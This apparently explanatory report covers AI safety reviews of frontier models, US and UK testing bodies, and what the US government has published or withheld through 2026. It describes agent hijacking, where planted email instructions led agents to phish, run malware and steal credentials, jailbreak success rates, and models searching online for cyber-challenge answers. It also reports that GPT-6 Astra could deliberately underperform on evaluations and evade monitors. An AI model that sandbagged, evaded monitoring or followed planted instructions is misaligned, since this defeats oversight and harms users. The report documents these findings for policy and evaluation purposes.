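# Public access to unpublished AI safety reviews

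## What is an AI safety review, and what does it mean for one to be unpublished?

An AI safety review is an assessment of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards or its behaviour. AI laboratories review their own systems, and government bodies and outside evaluators review them too. Reviewers focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on a few dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. They often do their main work in the weeks before a model's release, and the laboratory usually puts one or two of the resulting documents on its website on release day. Much of the rest is never published, so researchers, journalists and legislators who want to know what the reviewers found have to piece it together in other ways.

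### What reviewers do

A review is based on evaluations, which are tests or sets of tests of a particular model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described its evaluation methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* during its first year of work, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The tests that need the fewest resources are automated. Testers give the model questions or longer tasks, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric that subject experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, testers also give the model tools and a software wrapper that lets it act over many steps. They then set it a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

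Other tests need people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. They may follow the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a specific crime, or start from a loose goal (UK AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. This is slow, and they usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies are slower still. They compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

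Reviewers also try to bypass the safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to keep users from reaching a dangerous capability. The strength of these safeguards is separate from the capability itself. A model that can produce detailed information about pathogens can have safeguards that are very hard to bypass, while a model that can produce little of it can have no effective safeguards.

UK AISI sorted this work into three tiers of effort. The light tier was automated and took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result would trigger the standard tier, which added some manual work and took another one to two weeks. The elevated tier would come next, with full red teaming that could take several weeks. So "the government reviewed the model" might mean a few days of automated questions or a month or more of attacks by experts.

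A score also depends on how hard the testers tried, because better prompts, extra training or better tools can improve a model's performance. Early on, UK AISI admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would. It also thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. More recently, OpenAI reported in its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations and escape detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

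A review ends with a decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. UK AISI aimed to set capability thresholds in advance, so that everyone would know which results should trigger which precautions.

### Who the reviewers are

The main civilian tester in the US government is a small centre in the Commerce Department that has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is still the more useful name because most of the centre's agreements and assessments carry it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation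 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

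The centre's place within the government is somewhat unclear. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency, treats it as part of NIST. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, calls it an independent division of the department, but also says that the head of the centre's "parent institute" is its acting director. Former officials quoted in the story said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

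UK AISI is the British counterpart, with about eight times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. On 22 July 2026 the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would break up the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent at the time, and move the institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute's official page, *AI Security Institute*, now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent.

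The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the office demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself, whereas CAISI depends on developers' consent.

Laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have access to their own models before anyone else and for longer. Private evaluators usually test a model by agreement with the laboratory that built it. These evaluators include METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The laboratory decides what access they get and often has a say in what they may publish.

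### One model's path to release

Suppose an American laboratory has trained a model called Heron. Its staff test Heron during training and again at the end. They write up the risks for the company's leadership and hire a private evaluator to check the parts they are least sure about.

The company then goes to the government under the White House framework, a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework is secret, so the steps below follow the public order that called for it, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The company can ask whether Heron counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If it does, the company can give the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before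 giving it to trusted partners, the organisations cleared for early access.

CAISI can test Heron under its own agreement with the company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see the underlying capability, and that evaluators from across government may take part. Several agencies may therefore hold copies of the findings. UK AISI may test Heron as well. If the US testers work at a pace similar to that of the British tiers, 30 days is tight, because the first two tiers alone take two to four weeks when run one after the other. A company can give CAISI access earlier.

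The order's review provisions cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the process doesn't end in a licence and the company itself decides whether to release Heron. The company publishes a system card, which is its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and puts the model on sale.

| Step | Documents it creates | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own tests | Test logs, transcripts, internal risk report | The laboratory |
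| Private evaluation | Contract, evaluator's report | The evaluator and the laboratory |
| Designation as a covered model | Classified benchmark results, the decision | NSA; the laboratory, as far as officials choose to share them |
| CAISI tests | Testing agreement, findings, other agencies' comments | CAISI and the agencies that took part; the laboratory holds the agreement and any feedback |
| UK AISI tests | Findings | UK AISI, in the Cabinet Office; the laboratory, if it receives a copy |
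| Release decision | Memo or minutes | The laboratory |
| Release | System card | Everyone |

### Five things that can be public or secret

A review can be partly published, though people often talk as if it were either published or secret. Five things about it can be made public or withheld independently: the fact that it took place, the rules it followed, the methods the testers used, the results, and the decision that came afterwards.

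The US government's review of GPT-6 Astra is a good example of an unpublished review. The public knows it took place because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that the company had submitted the model, and he called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that neither the companies nor the administration have to release results or say who took part. The rules of the review are also confidential. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* relays a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the government didn't ask for any changes. The public therefore knows that a review happened and has a company executive's word for how it ended, but knows nothing about what happened during it. The absence of requested changes is equally compatible with a clean result,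 a worrying result that officials decided to accept, or tests too light to find much.

OpenAI's review of the same model is far more open. The company published unfavorable results, including that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even the first item on the list can be only partly public. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders therefore know the total but can't tell which models CAISI tested or when. By contrast, NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on CAISI's page. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so CAISI didn't need a confidential agreement with the developer to test it.

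A reviewer can publish its methods without publishing what it found in any particular model. UK AISI, for example, wrote its tests in Inspect, a software framework it gives away, and has publicly explained how it grades answers and sets baselines.

The reverse also happens, where the public can see a decision but not what led to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) attributes them to a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. An opinion piece from August, Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, treats them as a case of the administration judging a model unsafe to release. Without the results or the reasoning, an outsider has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

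The same opinion piece makes an argument about rules that depends on distinguishing among the five. It accepts that some details of an evaluation could help an attacker and should stay classified, but says that the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one pose no such danger. A government could publish those and still keep the test questions secret.

### Four kinds of unpublished report

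An unpublished review is one that nobody has released to the public. The reasons vary, and they matter a good deal to anyone trying to obtain it.

A classified report contains information that officials have formally marked as a risk to national security if disclosed. Only people with clearance may read it, leaking it can be a crime, and the company whose model it describes can't waive the restriction. The NSA's benchmark is classified. Much of CAISI's work probably isn't, since its stated job is to lead unclassified evaluations, although its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. Classification therefore may not be the reason CAISI has said nothing about a given model.

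A commercially confidential report contains information a company shared with the reviewer on condition of secrecy, such as how a safeguard works or what a product that rivals don't yet know about can do. Contracts and trade-secret law protect this information, and the company can waive that protection. Government access to covered models under the June order comes with such confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms.

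A shelved report is finished or nearly finished, but the body that wrote it has decided not to publish it or has never made a decision. There may be no legal obstacle to publication. For example, the Heron report would be shelved if CAISI's director resigned before signing it off and the next director left the draft in a folder.

A never-written report is one that outsiders might reasonably expect to exist but that doesn't. The testers ran their tests, told the laboratory on a call what they saw, and moved on to the next model. They will still have left logs, slides and emails.

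It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a report was shelved or never written. The Associated Press story in ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August 2026, but it did not establish whether CAISI's staff still write full reports and file them away or have largely stopped writing them. Similarly, FedScoop reported that NIST had not shared meeting records from the consortium of about 280 organisations it set up in 2024 to advise on AI measurement.

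A report can also be unpublished for several reasons at once. The Heron report might have a classified annex and a main text full of the company's secrets, and CAISI might not have decided to publish any of it. If the company agreed to disclosure, the annex would still be classified, and someone at CAISI would still have to decide to publish the rest.

### What a freedom-of-information law does

A freedom-of-information (FOI) law gives the public a right to request records held by public bodies, normally without giving a reason. The public body must search for the records and release them unless an exemption, meaning a legal ground for refusal, covers all or part of them. The US federal statute is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and Britain and the EU have their own access laws. Nobody can use FOIA to get records from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't be used to obtain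 Heron's internal risk report while only the laboratory has it. Once the laboratory sends a copy to CAISI, a public body, a requester can ask for that copy, though the company's secrets may well fall under an exemption. An FOI law also covers only records that exist. If CAISI never wrote up its tests of Heron, a request for "the report" will produce nothing, but a request for the logs and emails might produce some records.

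## What has the US government published about its AI reviews, and what has it withheld?

Since late 2024, the US government's CAISI and its predecessor have published at least seven reports on particular models. The first two covered closed American models, whose developers keep the files to themselves and sell access. Every later report has covered Chinese models that anyone can download. In the summer of 2026, the White House set up a second review process, led mostly by security agencies, and it has published almost nothing about how that process works.

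### The joint tests of 2024

When CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, it tested two models jointly with UK AISI before their release and published a report on each. The first report, from November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, from December, covered OpenAI's o1. NIST lists both among the centre's publications.

The institute published these reports even though it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. This makes it less convincing to attribute the later lack of published reports on American models to developers sharing them under confidential agreements.

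The terms may have changed since then. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it didn't say what had changed. Later that month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

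### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

The most detailed published review is CAISI's 30 September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

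NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, of which the American model solved over 20% more. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on the 13 performance benchmarks.

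The gap was wider on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants malicious instructions where an AI agent will read them, such as in an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. The testers also tried a common technique for jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. R1-0528 then responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

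The report had a political purpose, and NIST was open about it. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the release to announce that "American AI dominates". That isn't a good reason to dismiss the numbers, because anyone can download the DeepSeek models and rerun the public benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks, so they have to trust CAISI's results for that part of the comparison.

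CAISI published two more reports of this kind before June 2026. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

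### More than 40 evaluations, mostly unpublished

Four days later NIST gave its figure of more than 40 evaluations. Some people have since taken this as the number CAISI had published. For example, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* says the agency published more than 40 evaluations that gave everyone a shared public baseline.

This is a mistake, because NIST described the evaluations as "completed", not published. By then CAISI and its predecessor had published five identifiable reports on particular models. Even if each of the seven models in the 2025 DeepSeek report counts as a separate evaluation, the total is only 11. NIST doesn't explain what it counts as one evaluation, so outsiders can't calculate the exact share published, but most of the centre's results were clearly unpublished before the White House intervened.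 The June 2026 order described below stopped the publication of reports that were already fairly few.

Withholding wasn't new in 2026 either, since NIST had earlier shelved a finished report on a red-teaming exercise.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft gave it 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

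The Federal Register carries the order's full text. Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and CAISI's name doesn't appear in the order. The benchmark leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which are part of CAISI's remit. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to.

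Section 3(b) of the order called for what became the White House framework and set its 30-day limit on early government access. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order protects what companies hand over, but it classifies only the benchmarking process. Section 3(b) does not require the government to keep the framework secret. Within days of the signing, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would take part.

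Section 2(d) directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would coordinate their scanning for vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they found, and decide which to patch first. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws.

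Most of what is known about GOLD EAGLE's secrecy comes from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing four agencies for records. Its claims are one side's allegations. Protect Democracy says that the White House hasn't named any participating company or disclosed the terms of participation or the programme's legal authority. It also believes that the programme's information-sharing depends on liability protections in a 2015 law, which were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them.

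Although GOLD EAGLE doesn't review models, its records could include direct evidence of what they can do in a cyberattack, such as a list of serious flaws that a particular model had found.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause was to last while officials implemented the order. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Its sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

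The instruction quite likely exists, but its exact wording and scope are uncertain. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the text of the instruction isn't public. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted reply, which described the implementation of Trump's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort". Transformer treated the halt as established fact in July and, citing two sources familiar with the centre's role, reported that the testing had continued.

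The first objection on record from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), dated 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that adversaries might steal technology or attack AI systems. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek as a warning that had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

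If the Journal described the pause correctly, it should have ended when the administration finished the framework, which the administration says it did by its deadline at the start of August. Yet in November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause may have become permanent without an announcement. The centre has also lacked a permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, which could have delayed publication.

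### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the government made its most forceful known decision about an AI model. Most of this chronology comes from Protect Democracy's complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a directive to Anthropic and gave it ninety minutes to comply. The directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the company's most advanced models. According to the complaint, the government had never used that export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

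Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a limited set of organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The organisations' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public. On 30 June the bureau lifted all its export controls on both models.

A newsletter article, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, describes the directive a little differently, saying that the government restricted the two models to citizens and that Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic could not quickly tell citizens from other users, though neither source confirms this.

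According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested "the model" only days before it went offline, though Transformer doesn't specify which of the two models it means. It also reports that Chris Fall, then the centre's head, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. It concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. If this is right, CAISI's full findings would show what officials could have known about the models but might not explain why they acted.

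The company didn't publish the findings either. Transformer notes that Anthropic's system card for the two models lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The same is true of OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6, a model whose release the administration delayed and then approved. Protect Democracy believes that OpenAI also made a private agreement with the government in late June to limit its newest models to vetted partners. It makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim that the plaintiff thinks is true but can't yet prove.

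### The finished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had completed the framework on time, but declined to describe its contents. According to the complaint, which quotes an Axios report, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said that just because things were unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

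The official's answer shows that officials could publish the framework, unlike the NSA benchmark, but have chosen not to. Protect Democracy says officials have shared it with a select group of AI companies, so some of the firms under review can read the rules while their competitors, Congress and the public can't.

The public knows about the framework almost entirely from the executive order. The order doesn't show what standards a model has to meet, what happens if testers find something alarming, which companies have agreed to take part, or whether the final framework follows the order closely. CBS News reported in September that the White House had not indicated when it might publish the text, and that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to urge its release. The framework was still unpublished in December 2026.

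### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI didn't go completely silent after the June instruction. It published at least two assessments in July, both of Chinese open-weight models.

The first was its 21-page report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July and released by NIST on 17 July. The testers judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. They rated its overall capabilities as equal to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities as equal to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

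CAISI also checked the claim by GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written and that couldn't have been in the models' training data. Outsiders don't get corrections like this when CAISI doesn't publish its reviews.

The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without the malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

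NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows that testers can describe their methods without revealing the tests. For the private cyber safeguards benchmark, CAISI says it used 30 requests, lists the kinds of activity they covered, and describes how it picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, but it doesn't print the requests. CAISI gives less detail about the biological benchmark, which covers a more dangerous subject. Its description is only two sentences long and omits the number of questions.

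The second July publication was CAISI and UK AISI's joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Moonshot AI model. The testers put it in a simulated company network and counted how many steps of an attack it completed. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directed it and gave it network access. Its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other headline estimates because, NIST cautions, it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores are based on more.

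Either the June instruction never covered Chinese models, or somebody approved these two reports. CAISI doesn't seem to have published any later report on a particular model by December. In late November, NIST's page for the renamed centre still showed GLM-5.2 as its news item, but the page is incomplete and doesn't show Kimi K3.

### Are only foreign models reported?

Since the start of 2025, every report CAISI is known to have published about a particular model or developer has been about Chinese open-weight models. Its last report devoted to a closed American model was on o1, in December 2024. That was about 18 months before the June instruction, so the instruction can't have started the pattern.

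The pattern applies to the subjects of the reports, though, and not to all the data in them. CAISI needs American models for comparison, and it prints their scores. In the GLM-5.2 report these include results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ExploitBench, which scores a model on how far it gets towards a working exploit for known flaws in the software engine inside the Chrome browser, gave these results:

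| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% |

Five weeks after the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, the centre released cyber scores for some of the most capable American models in the appendix to a report about a Chinese model. CAISI tested versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Anthropic had at first offered one of the models, Mythos, only to a limited group of organisations.

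These scores are useful, but they fall well short of a review. The GLM-5.2 report omits what CAISI's experts found when they attacked the American models by hand, how those models performed on biological or chemical weapons tasks, and what CAISI told the companies to fix. Readers also see only the models that CAISI chose for comparison. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government had taken offline a month earlier, aren't in the report's table of capability scores.

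Access and policy are both plausible reasons for the pattern, and they are hard to separate. CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, and the AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. An American open-weight model would be a good test, because it needs no agreement but isn't Chinese. CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, but only as a comparator. This suggests that policy matters at least as much as access, although one model is limited evidence.

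Some of the centre's work on American models may also reach the public through other organisations. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale published these results in its own name, and they don't show whether the centre has used the test or what it found if it did.

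The table below compares the main reviews on the five things a reviewer can disclose, as of December 2026. "Decision" means a government or company decision about releasing or restricting the model.

| Review | That it happened | Rules | Methods | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Public | Agreements announced | Public in part | Public | Public: both models went on sale |
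| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Public | Public mandate in the AI Action Plan | Public, except the private benchmarks | Public | None to make: models already available |
| CAISI's other completed evaluations, to May 2026 | Only the total | Agreements announced, terms not given | Mostly unpublished | Mostly unpublished | Mostly unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Press reports of a CAISI test | Export-control authority known, criteria not | Unpublished | Unpublished | Public, without the findings behind it |
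| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Public | No agreement with the developer needed | Mostly public, private questions withheld | Public | None to make: model already available |
| CAISI and UK AISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Public | No agreement with the developer needed | Public in part | Public, preliminary | None to make: model already available |
| GPT-6 Astra under the White House framework, 2026 | Disclosed by OpenAI | Unpublished, though not classified | Unpublished; NSA benchmark classified | Unpublished | Release public; OpenAI says officials asked for no changes |

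## Why are reviews withheld, and which reasons hold up?

The White House hasn't said why it is keeping its framework secret. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that in August 2026 officials told a handful of companies that they wouldn't publish the framework. Semafor got no answer when it asked why. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else. The arguments for secrecy therefore come mostly from others, including government testers, researchers and an industry body. Six of these arguments are worth taking seriously, but they justify much less secrecy than the US government now practises.

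### Results could help attackers

A review may record how testers got dangerous help from a model and which tricks beat its safeguards. Reviewers should withhold these details because attackers could exploit a published weakness before the developer fixes it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, makes this argument most carefully in its *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where a report gives no instructions but makes people aware that they could misuse AI in a particular way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

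This is a good reason to withhold detailed methods and results, but nothing else. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review.

Even an alarming result can often be published. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Readers can understand that finding, and question the companies about it, without seeing the plans. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on naming vulnerable models is less clear. It favours naming a model that is already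 publicly available, but elsewhere advises against naming one with a seriously exploitable weakness.

The Forum also lets disclosure depend on the result. Evaluators would publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and less when they find that it has one. Each choice is reasonable, but together they let an attacker draw conclusions from what is withheld. If a laboratory published the biology score of its last model but not of its new one, an attacker can guess that the new model has a dangerous capability. Evaluators could reduce this problem by deciding, before they run the test, what they will publish.

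### Published test questions leak

Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text. If testers publish their questions and answers, some will end up in that text, and later models may score well because they have memorised the answers. Researchers call this contamination. To prevent it, *Best Practice* (2026) recommends keeping questions, answers or both private. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US and the UK.

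Recent evidence supports this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Rewording the questions may not help much. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can also lead a model to the right answer. Models can also look up answers during the test. NIST describes cases from CAISI's logs in which models went online to find walkthroughs for cyber challenges.

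The damage from a leak depends on the type of test. A leaked test of dangerous knowledge can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked test of safeguards is probably worse, because a developer can train the model to refuse the requests in the test while it still answers similar ones.

Contamination therefore justifies withholding test items and their answers, which are only part of a reviewer's methods. NIST withholds them for this reason in one of its own programmes, but it has made public that the programme exists and what it covers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 the agency announced a series of tests in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video that use data developers can't see.

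Keeping test material private also prevents outsiders from finding the testers' mistakes. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, publishes logs of how models attempted its tasks. After people discovered that models could exploit information left in the projects' version histories, outsiders used the logs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI had been running a version of the same benchmark with internet access, and had to read other evaluators' transcripts to discover that they were running it without. In advice NIST published in 2025, CAISI recommends sharing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest for future testing. Evaluators who can't do that can still share their test settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

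### Laboratories might stop cooperating

CAISI can't force a company to hand over a model. Companies cooperate partly because they expect testers to protect their secrets, and they may stop if testers publish them. Testers should therefore promise confidentiality. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) similarly argues that sharing results unilaterally with other countries' institutes could harm relations with developers, though the risk is probably lower once the model is on the market. A legal form of the argument, from the US court case *Critical Mass*, affects what people can get through FOIA.

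The argument that publication drives laboratories away has force, because an agency that can't demand access has to bargain for it. But there isn't much evidence that this happens. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the US and UK institutes after the joint reports of 2024. When the White House halted CAISI's public reports, OpenAI was among the companies that talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

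Access is fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly didn't give UK AISI some of their new models before release in September 2026. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays a Politico story, attributes this to a White House request that American officials test the models first, and doesn't mention any objection to UK AISI's published evaluations. Secrecy can also reduce cooperation. Semafor reported industry concern that firms the White House hadn't briefed might stay out of the voluntary reviews because they knew too little about them.

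Commercial confidentiality justifies withholding trade secrets in a review's methods and results. Before a launch, it may also justify withholding the existence of the review, which could reveal an unannounced product. It doesn't justify withholding the government's own criteria, and it shouldn't be used to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how evaluators could work inside laboratories, acknowledges that developers worry about both intellectual property and their reputations. It proposes letting the developer see a report before publication and redact a narrow range of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

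### Officials need to deliberate in private

Officials may give franker advice if they don't expect the public to read it, and decisions may be better as a result. This is a standard argument in government for keeping drafts and internal debates private, but no official seems to have made it publicly for the AI framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports only that the White House cyber office declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy, despite an agreement in September.

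The argument for private deliberation gets much weaker once officials have decided, as they have with the framework. It can still justify withholding earlier drafts and the names of officials who disagreed, but not the final rules. Officials can also announce that a review took place, what it found and what the government decided without revealing who argued for what.

### People might mistake a pass for a guarantee

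One argument for publishing no verdict is that customers might treat a pass from the government as a safety certificate. But current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus*. In its example, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it provided bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code.

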